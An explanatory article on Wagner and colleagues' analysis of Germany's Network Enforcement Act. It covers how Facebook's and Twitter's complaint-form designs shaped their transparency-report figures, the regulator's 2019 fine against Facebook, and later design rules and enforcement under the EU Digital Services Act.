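# Ben Wagner on Platform Transparency and Germany's Network Enforcement Act

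## What the German law required platforms to disclose

The Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG) is a 2017 German law that required large social networks to handle complaints about criminal content and report on them twice a year. In *Regulating transparency?* (2020), Ben Wagner, Krisztina Rozgonyi, Marie-Therese Sekwenz, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh asked whether the way Facebook and Twitter carried out the reporting duty made them meaningfully transparent. The paper was published at FAT* 2020, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Wagner and colleagues argued that publishing data is only part of transparency, because a company also decides how to collect, categorise and present the data, and so controls what a reader can see in them (visibility management). They compared the two platforms' complaint forms and reports, and argued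 that regulators can act on design, including dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users towards choices that serve the company and that they might not otherwise make. Their early example was a 2019 action against Facebook by the Federal Office of Justice (BfJ), the authority that enforced the Act.

Wagner was then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and now works at IT:U in Linz and at TU Delft. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, he had warned that companies could use voluntary commitments to AI ethics to avoid binding rules. The NetzDG paper is about a later stage, when a binding rule exists and a company has to decide how to comply with it.

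### Who had to comply, and how fast

Germany legislated after several attempts at self-regulation had failed. In *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, Heldt (2019) traces the law to online agitation against ethnic minorities, which peaked in 2015 and 2016 as refugees arrived from Syria. In early 2017 the youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested how the networks responded when users reported criminal posts. YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%, according to justice ministry figures quoted by the Council of Europe.

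The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) covered profit-making platforms on which users share any kind of content with one another or with the public. It excluded journalistic sites responsible for their own content, services for individual communication and platforms for specific kinds of content. Networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany were exempt from the duties on complaints and reports. In its draft, the German government expected that at most ten networks would have to report under this threshold.

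The Act created no new crimes. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, count 22 offences on its list, all already in the German Criminal Code. They include incitement to hatred, insult, defamation, threats, the use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations and the distribution of child pornography.

Once a network received a complaint about such content, it had to remove or block anything "manifestly unlawful" within 24 hours, unless it had agreed a longer period with the law enforcement authority. It generally had seven days to remove or block other unlawful content. It could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false, or on other facts, and could ask the author to comment first. It could also refer the case to a recognised self-regulation body within the seven days and accept that body's decision. The network had to tell both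 the complainant and the author what it had decided and why, and keep removed content as evidence for ten weeks. In the law's explanatory memorandum, lawmakers defined "manifestly unlawful" content as content whose unlawfulness can be established without an in-depth examination. Heldt objects that this does not specify when an examination becomes "in-depth".

None of these duties took effect until somebody complained, so section 3 of the Act also required networks to give users an "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available" procedure for complaining about unlawful content. The memorandum added that the procedure should be user-friendly but gave no further guidance on its design. As Heldt points out, that left the design largely to the platforms, and lawmakers probably did not foresee how much would depend on it.

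Under section 4, the BfJ could fine a network for a bad report or a bad complaints procedure, with a basic maximum of €5 million for either. The maximum was €500,000 for a network that failed to name an agent in Germany to receive legal documents, or whose contact person ignored requests from law enforcement. Section 4 also invoked a provision of Germany's Regulatory Offences Act that multiplies the maximum by ten when an authority fines a company instead of an individual. This produces the €50 million maximum given by Heldt and by Tworek and Leerssen. They mention it in connection with the removal duties, but section 4 does not limit it to complaint handling.

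These fines were for faulty systems, and the Act contained no separate offence of leaving one unlawful post online. Before the BfJ could base a fine on a particular post being unlawful, it had to obtain a court ruling that the post was unlawful. It needed no such ruling to fine a platform for an incomplete report, so the reporting duty was simpler to enforce.

### The half-yearly report

A transparency report is a document in which a platform publishes figures and explanations about how it handles content. The NetzDG required these reports from every covered network that received more than 100 complaints about unlawful content in a calendar year. Networks had to publish them in German, in the Federal Gazette and on their websites, within a month of the end of each half-year. The German government had at first planned quarterly reports, at an estimated cost of €50,000 each, or €2 million a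 year for ten networks.

Section 2 listed nine items as a minimum:

1. the network's general efforts against criminal activity on the platform
2. the ways to submit a complaint, and the criteria for deleting or blocking content
3. the number of complaints, by reason and by source (users or complaints bodies, such as hotlines)
4. the staffing, expertise, training and support of the units that process complaints
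5. membership of industry associations, and whether these have a complaints office
6. the number of complaints on which the network consulted an outside body
7. the number of complaints that led to deletion or blocking, again by reason and source
8. the time from complaint to removal, in bands: within 24 hours, within 48 hours, within a week, later
9. the measures for informing complainants and authors about decisions

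The third, seventh and eighth items supply most of the statistics, and all three are based on complaints about unlawful content that the network has received. A network that receives few such complaints, or that classes few user reports as complaints of this kind, will therefore publish small numbers for all three. Networks did not have to report how many posts they removed under their own rules without a legal complaint, how many people had seen an unlawful post before it came down, or an estimate of how much unlawful content they carried. Tworek and Leerssen warn that, without such an estimate, readers cannot compare the removals with the overall volume of illegal speech.

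Heldt finds two purposes for the reports in the Act's explanatory memorandum. Lawmakers wanted them to create transparency for the general public and to supply the facts for "an effective impact assessment", that is, evidence of whether the law worked. The nine required items made that assessment difficult. Tworek and Leerssen note that a count of removals does not show whether hate speech has declined, and Heldt concluded from the first reports that they gave parliament no factual basis for revising the Act or writing a similar one.

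Even so, the reporting duty was the part of the law its critics liked. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, in its legal analysis *Germany* (2017), called for repealing the whole Act but suggested that lawmakers consider keeping section 2 in a different statute.

### Legal complaints and standard flags

Suppose a user posts a picture of a swastika with a comment urging people to set fire to a nearby refugee home. The post could violate several provisions of German law listed in the NetzDG, including those against using Nazi symbols, public incitement to crime and incitement to hatred. It could also break the platform's own rules, which are set out in its terms of service or community standards. Someone who wants the post removed can send a standard flag, which reports a breach of the platform's rules, or file a legal complaint through the channel that the NetzDG requires. The European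 Audiovisual Observatory, describing the second round of reports, explains that legal complaints had a special procedure and form, independent of the companies' own procedures.

A legal complaint required the platform to meet the statutory deadlines, give reasons for its decision and include the complaint in its half-yearly figures. The Act's wording was much less clear about whether a standard flag on the same post could also count as a complaint about unlawful content, and the BfJ and Facebook disagreed over this in the 2019 case.

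Either route could easily lead to the same outcome for the post. Tworek and Leerssen report that Google, Facebook and Twitter all checked a legal complaint against their own rules first and considered the Criminal Code only if the post passed that check. The swastika post would probably have been removed for breaching community standards, and the company would still have recorded a successful legal complaint. Google reported that it made most of its removals under its own rules; Facebook and Twitter did not publish the split. Tworek and Leerssen infer that the Act's main effect may have been quicker and more consistent enforcement of company rules inside Germany. The Counter Extremism Project (2019), an advocacy group, suspected that companies removed content under their own standards to avoid the risk of liability under the Act.

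### The over-removal objection

The main free-speech objection was that the Act would lead platforms to delete lawful posts. Judging a post under German criminal law takes legal expertise and time, so critics argued that short deadlines and large fines would make granting most complaints the safest course, regardless of merit. The early figures do not fit that prediction. According to the Counter Extremism Project, Facebook removed content in response to 21.2% of legal complaints and Twitter in response to 10.8%. Heldt also read the reports as a sign that the fear had not come true. Rates that low rule out routine deletion on request, but not over-removal on a smaller scale, because the reports contain only counts and readers cannot tell how many of the deleted posts were lawful.

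### Other regulations and the repeal of the reporting duty

Wagner and colleagues contrast the NetzDG's transparency requirements with those of other regulations. In a draft amendment to the Act, the German government (2020) also compared it with the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which has included rules for video-sharing services since 2018. The directive covered small and single-subject providers, which the NetzDG exempted. It also divided responsibility among the member states, whereas the NetzDG let the BfJ fine a network for offences committed outside Germany. The draft proposed to make the transparency reports more informative and easier to compare, and it addressed how easy the reporting channels were to use. The government had evidently concluded from two years of reports that the Act's original wording was too loose on both points.

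The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 then displaced the German law. It sets common rules for online platforms, with stricter duties for the largest. Platforms must provide accessible channels for reporting illegal content and publish regular transparency reports, and the largest must also undergo independent audits. Because the DSA is a regulation that applies directly in every member state, Germany had to review and adapt its existing law, as the government explained in its bill to the Bundestag.

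Germany's implementing statute, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, repealed the NetzDG's reporting rules but kept part of the Act. According to the official text in the Federal Law Gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), it struck out sections 2 to 3f, removing every duty to report and to handle complaints, and also removed the two-million-user threshold. It kept the duty to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents, with a fine of up to €500,000, but limited that duty to networks that have no seat in another EU member state. The duty therefore does not apply to Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), which have their EU seats in Ireland. Summaries commonly describe the change as a plain repeal. For example, Kieran Maynard's *Wer einen Transparenzbericht veröffentlichen muss*, an overview of reporting laws worldwide, lists the NetzDG as repealed on 14 May 2024. The contents list in Lexmea's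 *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, an online copy of the statute, still shows the shortened Act, with a gap where the reporting rules used to be.

The new statute also sets different maximum fines for two failures that the NetzDG had punished alike. Larger companies that Germany supervises under the DSA can face fines of up to 1% of their worldwide annual turnover for a missing or faulty transparency report, and up to 6% for a missing or faulty channel for reporting illegal content.

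Users can still report a post either as a breach of the company's guidelines or as illegal content. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate, found that the largest platforms and search engines all design these two routes differently. Reporting a guideline breach usually takes a few clicks, while reporting illegal content often involves an extra confirmation, personal data and legal terminology.

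## How Facebook's and Twitter's complaint forms shaped their figures

For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 legal complaints and Facebook reported 886, although Facebook had more users. Nothing suggests that either company miscounted. Facebook had set up a separate form for legal complaints and published the number of times people submitted it. The steps users had to go through before a complaint was counted help explain why that number was so small.

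### Visibility management

The idea that companies manage what their published data show and hide comes from the organisation scholar Mikkel Flyverbom. Before Wagner's team used it, Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018), in *NetzDG-Berichte*, had applied it to the first NetzDG reports. They argued that the figures create a "field of visibility" that draws attention to unlawful hate speech in Germany and leaves other matters out of view, such as how platforms enforce their own rules.

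With visibility management, every number a company publishes can be correct, but readers can mistake it for a measure of something else. For instance, they may take a count of submitted forms as a measure of how much illegal content a network carries. This is different from withholding or falsifying data. The idea also doesn't depend on the company's motive. Heldt thought Facebook was pushing users away from its legal form, but she also wrote that speculating about its reasons would lead nowhere.

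The breakdown by offence in Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) reflects what complainants alleged. In the first half of 2018, Facebook deleted or blocked content in response to 218 complaints. The table has 537 entries for them because Facebook listed each complaint under every provision of the Criminal Code that the complainant had cited, even where it had removed the post for breaching its own Community Standards. The 114 entries under "insult" therefore count complaints that cited insult, not criminal insults that Facebook had identified. Facebook explained the multiple listing in a note beside the table, but the table does not show which crimes people commit on Facebook.

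Facebook's decision to leave standard flags out of its count is harder to classify. In October 2018 the parliamentary group of the right-wing AfD asked the German government whether Facebook met the aims of the reporting duty if it left out posts that users had reported through the ordinary menu, even when those posts touched on offences listed in the Act. If such flags were legally complaints, Facebook had withheld data; otherwise it had reported everything the law required, and the design of its form had kept the total low.

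### Two ways to file a legal complaint

Twitter included NetzDG complaints in its ordinary reporting menu. A user reporting a post could tick an additional box to make the report a complaint under the law. YouTube's process worked in much the same way.

Facebook kept its NetzDG complaint form separate from its ordinary feedback button. The button appeared next to each post and offered categories from Facebook's Community Standards, including nudity, violence, harassment, spam and hate speech. According to Heldt, none of these categories mentioned the NetzDG. The NetzDG form was in the Help Center, on a page that users could reach through a link in the Impressum, the page with information about the company. Heldt remarks that such a link is easy to recognise for someone looking for company information, but not for someone who wants to report hate speech. As soon as the first reports came out,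 the German broadcaster DW relayed an observation by *Der Spiegel* that the NetzDG form was much harder to find than the ordinary button.

Finding the form was only the start. Facebook asked complainants for:

- complete contact information
- links to the content, if available
- the sections of the Criminal Code that the content allegedly violated
- the specific statements or images at issue, and why they were unlawful
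- a court order, if available
- an electronic signature

The form also warned users that false statements could be punishable by law. Heldt points out that the rule behind this warning does not apply to statements made to private parties. The warning may have discouraged frivolous complaints, but she worries that it also deterred users with genuine ones, who are often unsure whether a post is illegal. Facebook's figures are not detailed enough to show how often that happened.

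Wagner and colleagues counted the clicks each design required to report a post under the law and under the platform's terms of service, and discussed how the designs affected user behaviour. They concluded that both companies nudged users towards the platform rules, as two of them later wrote in a follow-up study, *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin, 2025). Twitter's menu made the legal route much easier to find than Facebook's did, but it also put the platform's own rules first, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring Facebook's.

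Anyone, including a regulator, can repeat a count of clicks. But it is a crude measure, since choosing "spam" from a list and naming a section of the Criminal Code may each take one click or one field. Sekwenz and colleagues studied the 2024 interfaces of Facebook and TikTok in more detail. They mapped the reporting process screen by screen, including the text users had to read and the information they had to supply, and then discussed the maps with 12 regulators and professional reporters of illegal content. These participants saw the need for legal knowledge as a burden in itself, because users have to understand the law and distinguish it from the platform's rules.

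### The figures for 2018

The companies' first two rounds of reports covered all of 2018. The percentages are the share of reported content that each platform removed or blocked.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, January to June | 886 complaints naming 1,704 items | 264,818 | 214,827 |
| Removed or blocked | 362 items (21.2%) | 28,645 (10.8%) | 58,297 (27.1%) |
| Reported, July to December | 500 complaints naming 1,048 items | 256,462 | 250,957 |
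| Removed or blocked | 369 items (35.2%) | 23,165 (9.0%) | 54,644 (21.8%) |

Sources disagree about Facebook's numbers because a single complaint could name several posts. For the second half of the year, Raab (2019), in *Social networks publish their second transparency reports*, gives 500 complaints and 1,048 reported offences. The Daily Beast's *Germany Slaps Facebook With Fine for Under-Reporting and Misrepresenting Illegal Content Complaints* gives only the larger figure, as the number of complaints. It also compares this half-year figure with "over a quarter of a million" for Twitter over the entire year, although Twitter had reported that many in each half. The AfD's question and DW's article also wrongly describe Facebook's 1,704 items from the first half as complaints.

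The unit affects the removal rate as well. Facebook removed 21.2% of the items that users named in the first half of 2018, but 24.6% of the complaints led it to remove at least one item. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that Google counts items, so 1,704 is the fairer number to set beside YouTube's. (The YouTube total of 241,827 in Gollatz and colleagues looks like a slip, because their removal rate of 27.1% only fits 214,827.)

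Twitter's total for the first half of 2018 is 299 times Facebook's number of complaints and still 155 times its number of items.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, platforms A and B each carry 1,000 unlawful posts, and a different user reports each one. Both platforms remove 80% of the posts, whether the user files an ordinary report or a legal complaint. Platform A offers the legal complaint in its ordinary reporting menu, and 40% of users choose it. Platform B puts the legal form on a separate page, and 1% of users file it.

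| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legal complaints | 400 | 10 |
| Standard flags | 600 | 990 |
| Removals in the NetzDG report | 320 | 8 |
| Removals outside the report | 480 | 792 |
| All removals | 800 | 800 |

Even if both companies published honest reports, A would appear to have 40 times as many complaints and removals as B. The removal rate would not reveal the difference, because it is 80% in both reports.

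Now suppose A's convenient menu also attracts 3,000 legal complaints about lawful posts, and A rejects them all. A then reports 3,400 complaints and a removal rate of 9.4%, close to Twitter's real rate. It still carries the same 1,000 unlawful posts as B.

### How much of the gap design explains

Facebook's NetzDG figures left out posts that it removed after a standard flag or after its own detection software found them, so its low count does not show that it removed little. Staffing gives an idea of how much moderation took place outside the legal complaints process. According to Raab, Facebook had 63 people processing legal complaints in the second half of 2018, who also had other work. Around 2,000 people in Essen and Berlin checked content against the Community Standards.

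Twitter's high complaint count is poor evidence of widespread illegality. In the first half of 2018, Twitter took no action on about 236,000 of the 264,818 complaints. Many may have concerned lawful posts, or Twitter may have been too lenient. Gollatz and colleagues note that researchers could hardly verify the totals because they had no access to the raw data. For the same reason, they thought a rise in complaints would be ambiguous, since it could mean more hateful posts or more people using the form.

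There is still a good case that design was the main cause of the gap. Twitter and YouTube are very different services, but both let users file legal complaints through their ordinary menus, and both received more than 200,000 complaints in each half-year. Facebook, the largest of the three, hid its form and received fewer than 1,000. Heldt considered the complaint procedure the only meaningful difference between the networks and therefore the reason for Facebook's low numbers.

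The design of the complaint forms probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Facebook's and Twitter's figures. If equally many people on each platform had wanted to report unlawful posts, those on Twitter would have had to be about 300 times as likely to end up filing a legal complaint. This is conceivable when most Facebook users never see the form. But the platforms also differed in what people posted, who could see it and how much the company removed before anyone complained, and a comparison of three companies cannot separate these factors. Facebook's own total fell by 44% between the two halves of 2018, and Heldt saw no change in its complaint procedure then, so something other than design was also affecting the count. Facebook pointed to better complaints, since it removed almost the same number of items in both periods from fewer reports.

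The difficulty of finding Facebook's form is also unlikely to fully explain its low complaint figures. Staff at complaints bodies would probably find a hidden form more easily than ordinary users, yet Facebook recorded only 113 complaints from these bodies in the first half of 2018. In the second half, Twitter recorded 20,140 and YouTube 83,390. Facebook's count may not be exact, because it asked complainants to state whether they were a complaints body. The long form may have deterred professionals too, or they may have contacted Facebook in other ways. Facebook mentioned a close working relationship with jugendschutz.net, for example.

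Facebook's report did not include the number of standard flags in Germany that concerned potentially criminal posts. The BfJ assumed that this number was "considerable", in a statement quoted in DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the "missing" legal complaints users sent as standard flags, how many they gave up on, and how many never existed. The design of the forms can explain why Facebook's count was far lower than Twitter's, but the published data are not enough to determine how much of the 299-fold gap it accounts for, or which platform had more illegal content.

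Heldt had made most of this argument by June 2019, a few weeks before news of the BfJ's fine against Facebook. She connected the hard-to-find link to Facebook's complaint form with the low number of complaints, and concluded that the procedure very probably broke the law's requirement of an easily recognisable channel. In 2020, Wagner and colleagues added a way to measure the obstacles, a theory of how accurate disclosure can still obscure, and an argument that regulators could treat interface design as part of compliance.

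Heldt saw the complaint procedure as existing to protect users, with data only a by-product. She therefore thought Facebook had met the law's main objective, faster removal of hate speech, even though its figures were useless for evaluating the law. Wagner and colleagues were more concerned with transparency, and by that standard an uninformative report is itself a failure.

### When platform rules take priority over the law

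Both analyses used the platforms' forms and published totals. Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues obtained internal moderation records for *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* (2024). The records came from an anonymous, medium-sized German platform with about 720,000 posts a month, so the results do not describe Facebook or Twitter.

The researchers drew two random samples from the 2.9 million posts that users wrote between January and April 2019. One contained 800 posts of any kind and the other 800 posts that moderators had deleted. Two advanced law students classified every post under German law and under a list of typical platform rules, without knowing what the platform had decided or that one sample consisted entirely of deletions. Three senior colleagues, two of them with extensive legal backgrounds, helped settle disagreements. The two students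 agreed about 95% of the time on whether a post was legal.

Moderators had given a legal reason for only 29 of the 800 deletions, or 3.6%. The researchers called this preference for platform rules over legal grounds a key finding and linked it to the flagging designs they had studied in 2020. They also suggested that companies have more discretion over rules they wrote themselves and that legal analysis takes time. Some posts took the student coders more than 40 minutes.

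The researchers considered only three of those 29 deleted posts illegal. Among the posts that moderators had deleted for other reasons, they found another 28 that they considered illegal. If this platform had published its number of "legal" removals, the total of 29 would have been close to the researchers' 31, but a regulator could not have discovered from it that the two counts had only three posts in common.

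The researchers could justify only about a fifth of the 800 deletions under either the law or the platform rules on their list. Moderators had labelled many of the others with words such as "troll" or "provocation". One deleted post argued that Germany should not leave the EU, and another gave advice on buying a computer. The researchers concluded that moderators were following a third, unpublished set of standards, so the data do not quite show that platform rules took priority.

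That conclusion depends partly on the list of rules. The team built it from Facebook's Community Standards and those of a smaller platform, so some deletions may have followed rules that were not on the list. The samples were also small, and the researchers used a confidence level of 80%, which is lower than usual. Even with a wide margin of error, the reasons moderators gave were a poor indication of what they had removed, and the NetzDG reports relied on platforms to classify their own decisions in the same way.

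## When interface design becomes a matter for regulators

On 2 July 2019 the BfJ announced a €2 million fine against Facebook over its report for the first half of 2018. This was the first fine against a social network since the Act took full effect at the start of 2018. In its press release, which the German technology site Basic Thinking (2019) quotes, the BfJ said the report listed only a "fraction" of users' complaints about unlawful content. In the BfJ's view, this gave the public a distorted picture of the amount of unlawful content and how Facebook dealt with it.

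### The BfJ's case against Facebook

The BfJ considered Facebook's complaint form "too hidden", as the US Law Library of Congress (2019) explains in *Germany: Facebook Found in Violation of "Anti-Fake News" Law*. Facebook had not made it clear enough that there were two procedures, so people who wanted to report a crime used the standard feedback button. The BfJ concluded that Facebook had received many complaints about unlawful content as standard flags and should have counted them. It wanted any network with several reporting channels to explain the difference to users and to include complaints from all channels in its report.

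The BfJ also used Facebook's own Community Standards Enforcement Report as evidence. According to Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, discrepancies between that report and the NetzDG report led the BfJ to conclude that the NetzDG report was incomplete, particularly in the number of complaints that had led to a deletion or block. In the BfJ's view, the NetzDG report was meant to show as accurately as possible how well the complaints procedure worked, which it could not do by counting complaints from only one channel.

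The BfJ also found faults unrelated to the count. Facebook had not properly explained how it organised its complaint handling or made clear whether complainants learned the reasons for its decisions. Its information about staff language skills was also incomplete, according to the news report *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019). The €2 million fine covered Facebook's whole report, so it does not show how seriously the BfJ took the hidden form on its own.

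Justice Minister Christine Lambrecht sided with the BfJ and said that Facebook's selective count made the total artificially low. Facebook told DW that it was confident its reports were lawful but that "the law lacks clarity", and it planned to appeal. The BfJ told the Bundestag that this was still its only fine under the Act and was not yet final on 31 May 2020. The €2 million is therefore what the BfJ imposed in 2019, and Facebook may eventually have paid a different sum. When Wagner and colleagues published their paper earlier in 2020, they relied on an interpretation of the law that Facebook could still overturn.

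### From the complaint form to the reporting duty

Wagner and colleagues called the case "an early, indicative example" of how regulators could act against dark patterns and design practices more generally. They argue that an authority enforcing the reporting duty has to judge the design of the complaints procedure, because that design affects who complains and by which route, and the complaints that arrive by the legal route determine the figures in the report.

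The comparison of Facebook with Twitter and YouTube supports the first step, provided "affects" is not read as "fully determines". The second step follows almost directly from the wording of the Act, which required networks to count complaints. The Law Library of Congress notes that Instagram did not have to publish its own report because it had received too few complaints. A network with an obscure enough complaint form could therefore avoid the reporting duty altogether.

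The conclusion also depends on the premise that the law required informative figures, not just a correct count of the forms received. The BfJ accepted this premise, and Facebook's defence holds only if the premise is rejected.

A regulator could try to get informative figures without changing the design by making the company count every flag about potentially criminal content. The BfJ demanded this count as well. But a user who picks "hate speech" from a menu has not indicated whether they mean the Criminal Code or the Community Standards, so Facebook would have had to assess a very large number of flags under German law before it could count them. Counting rules also miss the complaints of people who gave up before sending anything, and only a better form can capture those.

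The BfJ would probably not have learned of the problem from users. In 2018 it received 704 notifications from people who said that a network had failed to delete illegal content in time, far fewer than the 25,000 a year it had expected. People who never found Facebook's form were unlikely to write to the BfJ about it. German media noticed the contrast between Facebook's total and those of Twitter and YouTube as soon as the first reports came out, and this drew attention to the form. Facebook's figures were a poor guide to illegal content on its platform, but they were useful to a regulator who could compare them with other companies' figures.

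### Dark pattern or inconvenient form?

Wagner and colleagues define dark patterns as "design techniques used to manipulate users". The legal article *'Dark Patterns'* (2020) adds coercion, and describes an interface that exploits users to get them to do something they would not normally do. EU lawmakers later chose a broader test for the DSA, whose recital 67 covers practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect".

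Facebook's design steered users towards the reporting option that was more convenient for the company. The standard flag was easy to find and, on Facebook's own reading of the law, did not trigger the statutory deadlines or count towards the report. A long form is not in itself a dark pattern. A tax return is also tedious, but the tax office does not offer a quicker alternative with fewer legal consequences.

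It is harder to establish what users would otherwise have chosen. The design distorted the choice of users who wanted a decision under German law and never learned that the form existed. But users who wanted a post removed and did not care which rule it broke may have preferred the standard flag even if they had seen both options. Twitter's totals suggest that many people will make a legal complaint if the menu offers one, but not how many of them understood the difference between a legal complaint and a standard flag.

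Facebook's form was probably a dark pattern by the DSA's test, because that test counts a design's effects as well as its intent. The case is weaker under stricter definitions that require intent, since a badly placed link can also result from indifference. The form's misleading warning about false statements comes closest to manipulation.

Other critics were less hesitant. In *Dark Patterns*, a paper for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Rieger and Sinders (2020) used the NetzDG as an example of how problematic design affects social media regulation. The German Marshall Fund's *Designing Against Dark Patterns* went further, arguing that the law's reporting processes had "spawned their own genre of dark patterns". It also blamed policymakers for neglecting design when they wrote the rules.

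### Objections to enforcement against design

Facebook had a reasonable legal point. The 2017 Act required an easily recognisable and directly accessible procedure but did not require networks to put the legal complaint in the ordinary menu. A company that risks a fine of millions of euros should be able to find out beforehand what the law demands. Defenders of the BfJ can reply that lawmakers often prescribe a result and leave the method to companies, and that a form most users cannot find does not achieve the result. This reply is convincing for a link in the Impressum but less convincing in closer cases, such as when a legal complaint takes four clicks and a standard flag takes three.

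Intent is also hard to prove without internal documents, such as design drafts or user test results. The BfJ did not need to prove it, because the NetzDG penalised negligent violations as well as intentional ones. Regulators can also compare two processes within the same product, as the DSA Observatory's *Investigation* of manipulative design did when it criticised Facebook for making accounts much harder to delete than to create. A company that has built an easy route for one purpose can hardly argue that it did not know how to build one for the other.

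Regulators' lack of design expertise is a more lasting problem. Finding out whether a sentence frightens people off or a category confuses them takes research with users. Unlike regulators, companies can run such tests on millions of people. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (2025) discusses how researchers and regulators could work together more closely on evidence about dark patterns, and recommends informal investigations as one way. This would help with individual cases, but companies would still control the product and most of the data.

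### The 2021 amendment and the Telegram fine

German lawmakers amended the vague wording, and from June 2021 section 3 of the NetzDG required a complaints procedure that users could easily recognise while viewing the content and easily use. A link in the Help Center or the Impressum was no longer enough. The amendment can support either side in the argument about Facebook's 2018 form. Lawmakers evidently agreed that a hidden form defeated the purpose of the law, but they would have had less reason to amend it if the old wording had clearly prohibited such a form.

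Facebook's *NetzDG* report (2019) recorded 674 legal complaints in the first half of 2019, up from 500 in the previous half-year but down from 886 in the first half of 2018. The period ended two days before the BfJ announced its fine, so the figure doesn't reflect Facebook's response to it. By January 2022, people who opened Facebook's separate defamation form and chose Germany as their country saw a notice about the NetzDG form, which they could use if they considered the content a criminal insult or defamation (Facebook, 2022). The notice only reached people who had already found the defamation form.

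In October 2022 the BfJ imposed two fines on the messaging service Telegram, one of them directly for its complaint channels. OMKB's *5 Millionen Dollar Strafe gegen Telegram* quotes the BfJ's breakdown of the €5.125 million total: €4.25 million for failing to provide lawful reporting channels and €875,000 for failing to name an agent in Germany. The first fine was more than twice Facebook's. Because the BfJ did not have to argue that a bad form had made a report incomplete, the Telegram case is a clearer precedent for acting on complaint procedures. It is a weaker precedent for acting on dark patterns because, according to the Counter Extremism Project, Telegram had not set up the required reporting tools at all.

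### Design rules in the Digital Services Act

The DSA contains much more explicit rules on design. Article 16 requires platforms to let people report illegal content through a mechanism that is easy to access and user-friendly. Recital 50 adds that the mechanism should be close to the content in question and at least as easy to find and use as the one for reporting breaches of the platform's rules. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties. Still, this one gives regulators a benchmark that the BfJ lacked in 2019, because they can now compare the mechanism for reporting illegal content with the platform's standard one.

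Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already governs. This exception excludes many familiar dark patterns, such as misleading cookie banners, but probably does not exclude a form for reporting illegal content.

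The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not give users a simple way to report illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission objected to unnecessary steps, additional demands on users and dark patterns, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A news report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* coverage says the Commission thought the design could be "confusing and dissuading" and might make Meta's mechanisms for removing illegal content ineffective. Meta denied breaking the law.

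The Commission settled this part of the case on 30 November 2026 without a fine. It accepted commitments from Meta, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* explains. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists the changes to the reporting process:

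- Users will reach the reporting mechanism within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.
- Meta will drop unnecessary requirements and fill in the web address and the name of signed-in users.
- Users will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation.
- Meta will clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports of rule violations.
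- It will remove emotionally manipulative language, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

Much of this would have fixed problems with Facebook's 2018 form, which was hard to reach, required users to cite sections of the Criminal Code and carried a legal warning. The Commission also described the main improvement in clicks, the unit Wagner and colleagues used in 2020. The case strongly supports their claim that regulators can act on design. It does not settle whether Meta's forms were unlawful dark patterns, because the Commission closed this part of the proceedings without a final decision that Meta had breached the DSA.

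The BfJ had criticised Facebook's separate legal form because users did not see both reporting options. The commitment to separate the two types of report is consistent with that criticism, since Meta now has to make the legal option easy to reach and the difference between the two clear, which the BfJ had also wanted.

Facebook's redesign will be a better test of how reporting forms affect the number of reports than the comparison of Facebook with Twitter was. If reports of illegal content on Facebook rise sharply after the changes, differences between platforms cannot explain the rise. A change in the amount of illegal content still could, so researchers would need to look for a jump that coincides with the redesign.

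Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has also formally asked several platforms for details of their reporting options, according to Das NETTZ. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the DSA over the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes similar February 2026 findings against TikTok as the first DSA enforcement action aimed at platform architecture. The earlier findings on Meta's reporting tools arguably deserve that description, although they concerned a much smaller part of the service.

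On 3 December 2026, three days after accepting Meta's commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements, criticising Meta for failing to give users adequate tools to report them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The wider case against Meta continues. Asked why there were no similar agreements in other investigations, a Commission spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

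### When a legal right burdens users

A prominent legal form can still be hard to use. In the 2025 study by Sekwenz and colleagues, the 12 experts first described their work and what they expected of different users. They then thought aloud as they went through the diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's reporting processes, and discussed how platforms could improve the design.

Facebook had separate versions of its process for Germany, France and Austria, and a fourth for all other EU member states. The researchers mention that these three countries had their own laws on online content before the DSA. This suggests that national laws shaped the interface, although the study did not examine why Facebook kept separate versions.

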